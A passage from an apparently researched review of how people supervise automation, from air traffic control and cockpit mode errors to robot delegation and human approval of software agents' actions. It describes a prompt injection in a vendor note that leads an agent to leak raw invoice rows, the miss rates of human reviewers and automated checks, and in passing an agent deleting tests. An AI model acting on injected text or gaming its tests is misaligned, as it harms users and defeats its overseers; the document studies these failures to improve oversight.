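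Switching to management by exception is reasonable for a minor task, since a missed mistake does little harm. The case for it is weaker under time pressure, because the simulator pilots missed more conflicts when they were rushed, and management by exception still requires the pilot to notice a conflict before the machine acts. The survey recorded what pilots wanted, so it isn't evidence that either arrangement was safer.

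### When a controller should step in

Dekker and Woods studied management by exception in air traffic control. Proposals in the 1990s would have let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, with controllers intervening only when there was trouble. No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents that could happen in one. They gathered four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot around a static picture of a future radar screen, and gave them made-up handbook pages with the new rules.

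In the main incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting failed too, so nobody knew its height. Its flight plan led to its home base, but it might land at the nearest suitable airport instead. The group could discuss the problem for as long as they liked, and they went through steadily weaker interventions:

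| Proposed intervention | Problem |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | "A mad scramble" for the controllers, with perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Have every crew announce each maneuver first | A flood of messages in the middle of an emergency |
| Take control of only the nearest aircraft | Nobody knows what the ones behind will do |
| Warn everyone about the silent aircraft | Nobody can tell them where it is going |
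| Leave it to the crews and their collision-avoidance displays | The controllers no longer help to solve the problem |

They did not agree on any of the first four options, and finally removed themselves from the situation. This last option was risky because the failure might also have affected the silent aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment.

Dekker and Woods conclude that a controller in this role faces a double bind. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which ones the problem will affect. That slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If the controller waits for better evidence, the situation will have deteriorated, and there will only be time to give detailed orders to a few aircraft. The controller then directs some aircraft while others fly freely in the same airspace, which the participants wanted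 to avoid.

Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. After an early intervention, they can't tell whether the problem they prevented would have occurred anyway. They may then become less cautious until a close call frightens them into intervening early again.

Deciding when to step in is harder still because the supervisor has to judge the other agents as well as the problem. Dekker and Woods define an *anomaly* as behavior of the underlying process that deviates from what is standard or expected. An *exception* is a judgment about how well others are handling the situation or will handle it. The radio failure was an anomaly, and whether it was also an exception depended on whether the surrounding crews could cope. In a software agent's work, a failed test is an anomaly. If the agent looks for the bug, the supervisor can let it continue, but if it starts deleting tests, the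 supervisor has an exception to deal with.

Automatic flags usually respond to measurements such as the distance between two aircraft or the density of traffic. If the threshold is low, the flags come too early to mean much and don't account for what the controller knows about the context. A high threshold means the controller takes over in the middle of a crisis. Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in software agents, where a high predicted risk of failure did not show whether intervening would help.

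Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep reporting how hard it is working to stay on target, so the supervisor can ask questions before a threshold is crossed. They also want supervisors to have options between watching and taking over. In one incident they describe, controllers found it easier to tell all aircraft which airspace to avoid than to direct each one. For someone supervising an AI agent, the equivalent would be a standing rule.

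This research had six participants and no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how often controllers would fail. It does show that experienced people could not agree on an intervention even with unlimited time, so a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Practice with the new rules might help, but Dekker and Woods expect it to make only a marginal difference.

### Letting pilots change the proposal

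A NASA-linked study, *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009), gave pilots one of those intermediate options. Airline pilots resolved conflicts with other aircraft in three ways: they executed a maneuver the automation proposed, accepted or modified the proposal, or planned the maneuver themselves. After each three-minute trial, they answered questions about the traffic with their displays still on. The questions tested situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next.

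| Pilot's role | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the proposal | 73% | 27.2 seconds |
| Accept or modify the proposal | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
| Plan the maneuver alone | 72% | 18.2 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the pilots answered about 7.6 seconds faster when they could modify the proposal than when they could only execute it. Dao and colleagues interpret the faster answers as a sign of better awareness, since a pilot who understands the situation knows the answer or where to find it. This gives some support to the idea that people examine a proposal more closely when they can correct it.

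However, the evidence has weaknesses. All the pilots executed proposals in the first block of trials and learned to use the route-editing tool only afterwards. Dao and colleagues found no sign that the pilots were getting faster during the first block, which makes practice a less likely explanation, but the training between blocks could still have helped. The researchers also left out five of the 17 pilots, who had difficulty learning the display and the tools, so the result applies to people who could master the extra option.

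Pilots in the first condition couldn't refuse proposals, so the study didn't compare the editing tool with binary approval. Faster answers also don't show that pilots with the editing tool caught more bad proposals.

*Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, a follow-up by Dao, Brandt and colleagues, analyzed data from seven pilots who flew 80-minute flights. Pilots took an average of 13.8 seconds to answer questions when they were mainly responsible for avoiding other traffic, and 16.9 seconds when automation was. Accuracy again did not differ reliably. The pilots also lost their conflict alerts in the automated arrangement, so the missing information, rather than the change in responsibility, may have slowed them.

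### Mode error and override in two crashes

An extra option can also confuse the person using it. A mode error occurs when someone gives a machine an input that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. Investigators think this probably happened on January 20, 1992, when an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could also descend at a chosen vertical speed, and the two modes shared one knob and one display window. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident, the window would show "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. A normal rate would have been about 800, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The aircraft hit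 a mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

The investigators judged a mode error highly probable but could not prove it. The crash also had other causes: the aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, the two pilots communicated badly, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Still, according to Aviation Safety Network, the investigators thought the design of the controls could have contributed. Airbus's display already named the active mode beside the number. After the crash, a redesign added two zeros to the vertical speed, so the same setting now reads "-3300".

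The danger came from giving two instructions the same input and nearly the same appearance. A software agent's supervisor could similarly approve an email to the mailing list by mistake if they press "y" to answer a question about wording just as the email prompt replaces it. Standing permissions also create modes. A supervisor who told the harness an hour ago to trust the email tool may now expect an approval prompt that never comes.

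In April 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A300-600 landing at Nagoya, Japan, knew that something was wrong but could not take control. The copilot had accidentally engaged go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away, but the crew kept trying to land. According to Olson, they pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to raise it, and because of the aircraft's design they could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

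The crew could already disengage the autopilot, but they didn't know they needed to because they couldn't tell what the autopilot was set to do. A clear statement of its current goal might have solved this problem, and so might a design that disconnected the autopilot when the crew took the controls. More buttons would not have helped. For software agents, a takeover should likewise first stop the agent from acting on the same files or accounts. Otherwise, a supervisor may remove a mailing list from a draft while the agent, still following its plan, puts it back.

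Redirecting automation can be harder than taking over from it. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, the cockpit equivalent of redirection, rather than taking manual control. A reprogramming error preceded the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew meant to send the aircraft to a point named Rozo and entered "R", which the computer matched to a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost all the way around, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice.

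### From cockpits to software agents

That flight computer could not ask whether the crew wanted to fly away from their destination. Redirecting a language-model agent is safer in principle because the agent can ask its supervisor to confirm. But pilots can study an autopilot's fixed set of modes in advance, while an agent may interpret the same sentence differently on two occasions. A supervisor who types "only our contact" is more likely to be misunderstood than a pilot turning a shared knob, though less likely to make a slip.

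Hahn and Hansman's pilots averaged more than 13,000 flying hours, while many agent supervisors have no training for the role. The pilots also handled only a few clearances in each descent, so these experiments provide little evidence about approval fatigue. A supervisor who reviews a hundred prompts in an afternoon could do worse than the pilots, although a programmer reviewing familiar code might do better.

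The biggest difference is that an agent can be paused and an aircraft in flight can't. A harness can hold a tool call while the supervisor reads it, which avoids much of the time pressure that made pilots worse at detecting problems. Pausing also eases Dekker and Woods's double bind, because a supervisor can step in early without yet deciding what to do. It helps less when delay does harm, as when an agent is repairing a website that customers are trying to use.

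The tendency to check only for what one expects probably carries over to supervising agents, since it doesn't depend on flying. A preview that repeats the supervisor's request and confirms each part would encourage this habit. Listing anything beyond the request first, such as the extra folder permission, would put it where the supervisor is already looking.

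## Experiments with people directing and correcting robots

Robot experiments are the closest older evidence on redirection, because the people in them give the instructions themselves, often to several machines at once, and choose how much detail to include. Pilots in the simulator studies mostly responded to someone else's proposals.

### Five ways to delegate

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five ways to instruct an unmanned military vehicle and pairs each with a duty for the subordinate. A supervisor can also use all five to instruct the agent that was about to email a project summary to a client's entire mailing list.

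| Method | Subordinate's duty | Instruction to the email agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report failure | "Our contact has the summary by five" | The agent emails the whole list, which includes the contact |
| Full or partial plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report failure | "Take the name from the contract, then send" | The contract names someone who has left |
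| Negative constraint | Avoid the named action or state, or report failure | "Don't use a mailing list" | The agent enters all the addresses one by one |
| Positive constraint | Include the named action or state, or report failure | "Our contact must receive it" | The agent adds the contact and keeps the list |
| Priorities | Do as well as possible by the stated values | "Privacy matters more than sending it today" | The agent misjudges who counts as an outsider |

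Miller expects supervisors to combine the methods. The instruction "Our contact must receive it, and nobody else may" combines a positive constraint with a negative one, and the harness can check both against the recipient field. It can't check a goal or a priority this way, because those depend on the agent's judgment.

Priorities suit situations that the supervisor can't foresee. In Miller's version, which he calls a policy, the supervisor writes rules and gives each a value, and the machine adds up the values that apply to each possible outcome. Suppose the contact receiving the summary today is worth 5 points, a stranger receiving it costs 20, and sending nothing scores 0. If the agent has one address and believes with probability q that it belongs to the contact, sending is worth

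5q − 20(1 − q) = 25q − 20

so the agent should send only if q is above 0.8. The supervisor never had to predict that the address would be in doubt. But they did have to choose the numbers, and with a penalty of 5 instead of 20 the agent would send at anything above even odds. Priorities are also the only method without a duty to report failure, since the agent can always do its best by the values it has.

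### The shared task model behind a playbook

Miller's Playbook, an interface for directing unmanned vehicles, lets a supervisor call a complicated task by name, as a sports coach calls a move the players have already learned. Each "play" is a task template that depends on a shared task model, a description of the task and its parts that both the person and the machine use. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, by Miller and Raja Parasuraman, argues that delegation needs a hierarchical model of this kind so that a supervisor can hand over a whole task or a small piece of one.

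In Miller's prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, the supervisor first selects a play such as "Airfield Denial". The task model already divides that mission into flying in, attacking and flying out. The supervisor must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. They can then press "Finish Plan" to have planning software fill in the rest, or open any phase and specify it further, down to individual waypoints (points on the map that an aircraft must pass through). The software reports when a plan is impossible, for instance because the target is too far for the available fuel. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections.

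An email play could have the same structure, with a required blank for the recipient, so that any disagreement over who "the client" is would come up at the start. (The prototype handled only plans and positive constraints. Goals and negative constraints were possible in principle, and a separate system handled priorities.)

No play covers everything, so a supervisor who gives a short instruction relies on a shared background of rules and priorities, which Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls a "backplane". In Miller's example, a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. Misunderstandings arise when an explicit instruction conflicts with these unstated assumptions. Miller proposes that the machine raise the conflict before acting, for example when a play would leave an aircraft dangerously low on fuel.

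Language models have far more of this background than the machines Miller wrote about, so a supervisor can give them shorter instructions. The supervisor still can't inspect that background, which may include what a confidential document is but not the fact that this client's mailing list includes two competitors. Miller also assumed that machines never deliberately mislead a supervisor about whether they are following instructions, though he qualified this with "to date at least". Designers of language-model agents can't rely on that assumption.

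### RoboFlag: plays, waypoints or both

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person commanded up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. The person could direct the robots by setting waypoints or by calling plays, such as patrolling the border or circling in defense.

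In the first experiment, players couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. The playbook interface raised the rate of successful missions and shortened the time they took. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This result is the most useful of the three for anyone adding corrections to an agent's controls, because a play sometimes suits the situation badly, and a player who also has waypoints can fix the part that doesn't fit and keep the rest.

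The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa, who took part in the research, explains in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005) that they differed in what kind of command the player could give and how many robots the player could command at once. A "superplay" combined several plays into a strategy for a group. The table gives the workload for each tested combination, as rated by players unless marked otherwise.

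| Command | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Plays only | Lower | Not tested | Lower |
| Superplays only | Not tested | Lower | Lower |
| Free choice of all three | Not tested | Not tested | High in simulation, especially with eight robots |

Parasuraman and colleagues found that players with flexible interfaces performed better when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Players also reported a significantly higher workload with eight robots than with four. This limits the case for giving supervisors many ways to intervene, because the flexibility stopped helping when they had the most to supervise.

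Furukawa's explanation is that choosing among so many options became too much work. He tested it by simulating the players' mental workload, with 1,000 runs for each combination of interface and number of robots, and the results broadly matched the ratings. But he had built in the assumptions that people take longer to decide when they have more alternatives and that players step in more often with eight robots than with four. The explanation is consistent with the ratings, but the simulation can't show that flexibility caused the loss. It also underestimated the workload of the interfaces used to command all robots together, until Furukawa raised the assumed rate of intervention for them.

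*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), a design proposal that Parasuraman himself co-wrote, describes the RoboFlag work as only a partial validation on a relatively simple task. It lists extra mental workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks to investigate.

A follow-up measured the second drawback, again with people supervising four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They acted faster when they repeated the same kind of task than when they switched to another, and switching took longer when the robots were more automated. Each switch slowed them by about the same amount whether they had four robots or eight. So if switching tires people more when they supervise eight robots, it is probably because they have to switch more often.

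Someone who has answered twenty approval prompts and then has to write a new plan is also switching tasks. In the decision model above, the time needed for a correction should include the delay from switching as well as the typing.

### How people cope with too many robots

People don't always use an interface as its designers intended. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments with 80 people. In one, 23 people guided three simulated robots to a series of goals, and the researchers predicted their performance by assuming they would attend to the robots in turn. In the most complex environment, people who had to steer two or three of the robots by hand did better than predicted. They had stopped assigning each robot a goal and instead spread the robots out, guided a robot only when a goal appeared nearby, and ignored goals far from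 any robot.

In effect, these people had invented their own play because the interface didn't provide one. A supervisor with too many agents might similarly stop reading email drafts in full and check only the recipients. This may be sensible, but the software would still record each approval as though the supervisor had read the whole draft.

High-level instructions also let people look away. In another experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems, and the robot sometimes got stuck. People who had laid out a series of waypoints were slower to notice this than people steering by hand. An alarm with a flashing icon removed the difference. A supervisor who redirects an agent and then turns to other work will likewise need an alert if the new plan fails.

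Whether people use an instruction depends partly on what the machine does after carrying it out. Eleven people directed three robots that had to tag three opponents, and the people were interrupted at random by a game of Tetris. One command moved the whole team to one place. Very few people used it when the robots then stopped and waited, but more did when the robots automatically found something useful to do after arriving. The plans people made with the second version also worked better while they were busy with Tetris. By the same logic, telling an AI agent to "send it only to our contact" is more useful if the agent then continues with the rest of its task.

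The last experiment compared ways of adjusting a plan. Thirty people chose routes for three robots that had to reach three places at coordinated times while staying out of danger. One display showed a map, on which the user could change one robot's path and see the others adjust. The other displays offered arrival times, exposure to danger, or a graph of one against the other.

People found the map significantly more work to use and made riskier plans with it. It saved time only when some areas were off limits. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that letting supervisors adjust the qualities of a plan, such as its timing and risk, can be better than letting them steer individual machines.

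The comparison was somewhat unfair to the map, because the researchers scored plans by total cost, which two of the other displays showed directly. A map that also showed the cost of each change might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who changes one field of a tool call can see that the field is now right but may not see how the change affects the rest of the plan.

### More control without better results

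Adjusting a planner's priorities has been popular with the people who tried it. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated air and sea vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. A planner proposed schedules, which operators could accept, reject or modify. Operators could also tell the planner what to optimize, and in the more flexible version they could combine several objectives.

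Operators with the flexible version rated their own performance and confidence highest. They were more aware of the situation, had more spare mental capacity and changed the planner's objectives less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly, but the extra control made the job easier, so it may still be worth having if the operator has other things to do.

Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft. They were encouraged to maximize the value of the targets and minimize the mission time. By those two measures, they made the best plans with an interface that didn't let them change the automated planner's objectives, but they gave the highest rating to the interface that gave them the most control over those objectives. Their preference may have been reasonable, because they explained in interviews that they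 had also weighed risk and other factors, which the two measures didn't include.

In any test of redirection, if the experimenter fixes the goal in advance, a person who uses an extra option to pursue something else they care about appears to perform worse.

Tokadlı had twenty pilots evaluate a playbook interface for working with an automated teammate. The pilots preferred it for collaboration, and interviews suggested that the teammate should communicate more like a human. This is evidence about what pilots want, and it is consistent with the older survey in which pilots strongly preferred to give consent before the automation acted.

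Later systems used plays to direct larger teams. In IMPACT, a US military research system, the operator calls a play such as air surveillance of a building. A software agent then recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel (*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, 2022). Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) write in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that one operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

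*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes an evaluation at an army training site in November 2021, where the swarm could include real and virtual vehicles. The results supported the idea that one person can command the swarm, but only two commanders took part, both trained on the system.

These larger teams are consistent with the RoboFlag result, because the software did much of the work that RoboFlag players did by hand. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, found that navigation was what limited how many robots a person could handle in a search task. They recommend automating navigation and leaving people to identify the targets. The equivalent for a software agent is to let it find files and write drafts while the supervisor decides who may receive them.

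A 2023 thesis, *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams*, compared delegating through a playbook with delegating single tasks and delegating whole goals in a simulated kitchen, while varying how badly the machine's abilities were impaired. Each form had strengths and weaknesses, so a playbook is not always the best level of detail.

### Blending a person's input with the robot's

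All of these people gave an instruction and then waited to see what the machine did with it. In shared autonomy, the person and the robot's own policy control a motion at the same moment. A common method blends the two inputs:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u is the motion the robot carries out, and α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose a person pushes a joystick to move a robot arm straight ahead at 10 centimeters per second, written (0, 10), while the robot would move at (6, 8) to reach a cup slightly to the right. With α at 0.5, the arm moves at (3, 9), halfway between the two.

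Designers usually make α depend on how confident the robot is about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013), infer the goal from the path so far, assuming that people take roughly efficient routes. A path that is a long detour on the way to one cup is evidence that the person wants a different one.

For example, suppose two cups are each 50 centimeters from the starting point. After 20 centimeters of movement, the first cup is 30 centimeters away and the second is 45. The path so far is direct if the person wants the first cup, but adds 15 centimeters to the trip if they want the second. If each extra 10 centimeters makes a path less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7, there is an 82% chance that the person wants the first cup and an 18% chance that they want the second. The robot can then raise α and help the person reach for the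 first cup.

How fast α should rise depends on users' preferences as well as on how accurately the robot guesses their goals. Dragan and Srinivasa compared an aggressive robot, which took over early, with a timid one, which waited until it was more confident. On hard tasks, people did better with the aggressive robot when it had guessed the right goal. When it had guessed wrong, they had to work against it, and the timid robot was better. On easy tasks opinions were divided, since some people preferred to stay in control even if that was slower. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that α should depend on both the situation and the user.

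A robot that waits until it is confident of the person's goal may help too late, because the goal often becomes clear only when the robot's hand has almost reached it. In *Shared autonomy via hindsight optimization for teleoperation and teaming* (2018), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues let the robot act while it is still unsure. It chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals, so it can move toward two cups at once and choose between them later. People grasped objects faster and with less input than with blending, but their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and control.

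The preference for control appeared again in a task where the person had chosen the goal and the robot was helping them reach it, so it can't be explained by the experimenters having scored the wrong thing. Some people value directing the motion themselves, and a designer who measures only speed will miss this.

The blending formula doesn't carry over to software agents. Even for robots, averaging fails when the person wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the robot would pass it on the right, because the averaged path can hit the obstacle. Most tool calls have the same problem, since there is no midpoint between, for example, sending an email and not sending it. The method of Javdani and colleagues transfers better. An agent that doesn't know whether a summary should go to one contact or to the project team can write the text, which it will need in either case, and leave the recipient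 field empty.

### Corrections in words

A person using only a joystick can direct a robot's movement but can't explain its purpose. *"No, to the Right"* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people correct a robot arm in words while it is moving. The person gives an instruction, then steers with a simple controller whose directions correspond to useful movements for that task. If the arm is heading for the wrong place, the person can add "to the right" or "no, towards the book". The correction changes what the controller's directions do, so the next push moves the arm to fit the new instruction.

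In their user study, people completed more tasks this way than with a robot that followed a single instruction on its own, or with shared control that accepted language only at the start. They also preferred it, citing reliability, precision and ease of use. Unlike the people in the study by Javdani and colleagues, they did not describe having to give up control to get better results. One likely reason is that they could correct the robot's understanding of the task and still handle the fine movements themselves.

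Remapping the controller could cause mode errors, because the same push has a different effect after each correction. A person guiding a robot arm quickly sees when it is going the wrong way, but a supervisor may not learn that an agent misread "only our contact" until the client replies.

Newer robots can act on broader objections. *Hi Robot* (2025), from Physical Intelligence and university collaborators, uses one model to reason about what the person said and another to control the robot's movements. The robot can respond to feedback during tasks such as clearing a table or making a sandwich, including a remark that an item isn't trash. Such a remark is much closer to redirecting a software agent than a correction like "to the right" is, because the robot has to work out which later actions to change.

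### Takeovers that teach the robot

When a person takes over, a learning robot can treat what they do as an example of what it should have done. The cost of this depends on how often control changes hands as well as on how long the person keeps it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), define the supervisor's burden over one attempt at a task as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the delay each one causes as attention shifts to the robot and back, and I is the average number of actions the person performs per takeover. If L is equivalent to 10 actions, ten takeovers of 5 actions each cost 150. Three takeovers of 20 actions cost only 90, although the person performs 60 actions instead of 50. So a supervisor who has already stopped to look at a problem should often keep control long enough to finish the difficult part.

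An earlier method from the same research group, *LazyDAgger* (2021), applied this idea by setting a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it. In simulation and in a test with a robot handling fabric, it led to about 60% fewer switches than an older method. ThriftyDAgger sets a limit on takeovers, and the robot requests one only when its situation is unfamiliar or it is likely to fail.

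Ten people tested ThriftyDAgger by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, the people performed 58% better on their own task and the robots performed 80% better. These gains came from the timing of the takeovers, since people could do the same things during a takeover under either method.

Those results no longer reflect how skilled robots are. Luo, Xu and colleagues, in *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (2025), trained real robots through human corrections and trial and error. The robots reached near-perfect success on a range of difficult tasks after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported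 similar training for a general-purpose robot model, using demonstrations, the model's own attempts and experts' corrections. On some of its hardest tasks, the rate of completed work more than doubled and failures fell by roughly half.

Both gains come from practice and corrections together, so they don't isolate the value of a takeover. They also measure the robot's performance, not the supervisor's fatigue. The newer work does add a long-term benefit that the decision model left out. The model valued a correction only by what it saved on the current proposal, but if the agent also learns from it, a two-minute correction may prevent the same mistake many times.

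That benefit depends on the agent drawing the right lesson, and software agents often keep no memory between runs unless a developer provides one.

### Which corrections were worth the effort

In these experiments, the best-supported extra option was a short command whose details people could adjust. It helped RoboFlag players who had four robots, though it slightly increased their workload. It had no measurable benefit for players with eight. Someone supervising many software agents should therefore probably have a few well-chosen plays and alerts, with detailed editing available but less prominent.

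Spoken corrections helped people who were already watching a single robot, and people liked using them. Taking control from the robot worked best when people did it only a few times and kept control long enough to finish the hard part. The evidence is weakest for steering individual parts of a plan when those parts have to fit together. People who did this worked harder and chose riskier routes.

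Nearly everyone in these studies could see the robots moving, and it is easy to recognize a stuck robot or an arm reaching for the wrong cup. An email that a software agent has addressed to the wrong people, however, looks much like any other email. The benefits measured here may therefore be larger than a supervisor of software agents should expect, unless the interface makes mistakes equally visible.

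## Controlled experiments with people overseeing software agents

A person supervising a software agent mostly sees text, such as a command waiting for approval or a summary of finished work, and must judge whether it contains a mistake. Several groups of researchers have planted mistakes in such text, or waited for agents to make their own, and counted how many people noticed. Only some of these researchers gave people options beyond approving or denying.

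### One dangerous command among many

The largest test of binary approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the permission prompts.

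Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The decision model above uses this as its lower detection rate. About 17% caught the command when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but each tester received only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

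Anthropic also ran the commands past an automated check, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that required approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

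The 13.6% may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete a real database. But a developer might also be less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it made the check the default setting. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, so the figures cover only failures to stop harmful ones.

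A redirect button would probably have done little for the 910 testers who approved, since they hadn't noticed anything to correct.

### What the approval screen shows

In Anthropic's trial the danger was visible in the command itself, but some harmful actions look fine on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

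Hossain and colleagues showed requests like this to 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about harmful ones. All four interfaces offered the same two answers, approve and deny, and differed only in what they displayed.

| Interface | What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
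|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and every earlier event, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Grouped by consequence | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

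The last interface shows the user's restriction, quoted at the top, and lists the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, the reviewer sees a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events on which that statement is based. The screen never labels the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect of sending the file with the restriction.

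Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People approved 66 of 120 harmful requests without the log and 39 with it. Grouping the same facts by consequence reduced this to 29, but the further reduction is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 105 of 120 to 103, a difference that is also uncertain.

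Grouping did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, but 30 decisions are too few to be sure.

Even with the conventional prompt, people refused 45% of the harmful requests, which is much better than with the prompts in Anthropic's trial. They made only 12 decisions, reviewing was their whole job, and half of the requests were harmful. Other experiments also include far more bad actions than most supervisors would see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tests rules that people write in advance, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the user's task.

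The false alarms matter more when bad requests are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, as in the decision model, and the rates from this experiment still apply:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Conventional prompt | Grouped by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved | 27.5 | 12 |
| Good proposals refused | 79 | 135 |
| Reading time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The detailed screen stops about 15 more mistakes, but it also causes 55 more needless refusals and takes nearly five hours longer. If each needless refusal wastes two minutes, the screen is worth using when a missed mistake is worse than losing about 25 minutes. Leaked invoices are easily that bad, but a badly named draft is not, so a developer should probably reserve the detailed screen for consequential actions. In practice, the rates would shift if bad requests were rarer, because people would grow less suspicious.

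Another option might also help reduce needless refusals. In the experiment, a reviewer who suspected that report.csv contained raw rows had to guess whether it did. With another option, the reviewer could answer "send it if it contains only totals", and the harness could check the file.

The consequence screen depends on a monitor, software that records which files the agent built from which data. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without people. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the number of runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 with one small language model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so it is unknown whether people would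 notice a wrong one.

### Checking finished work

An interface that is easier to use can make people more confident without helping them catch more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which a person supervises an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Participants in the first study found its long record of the agent's steps, with screenshots and summaries, repetitive and tiring to read.

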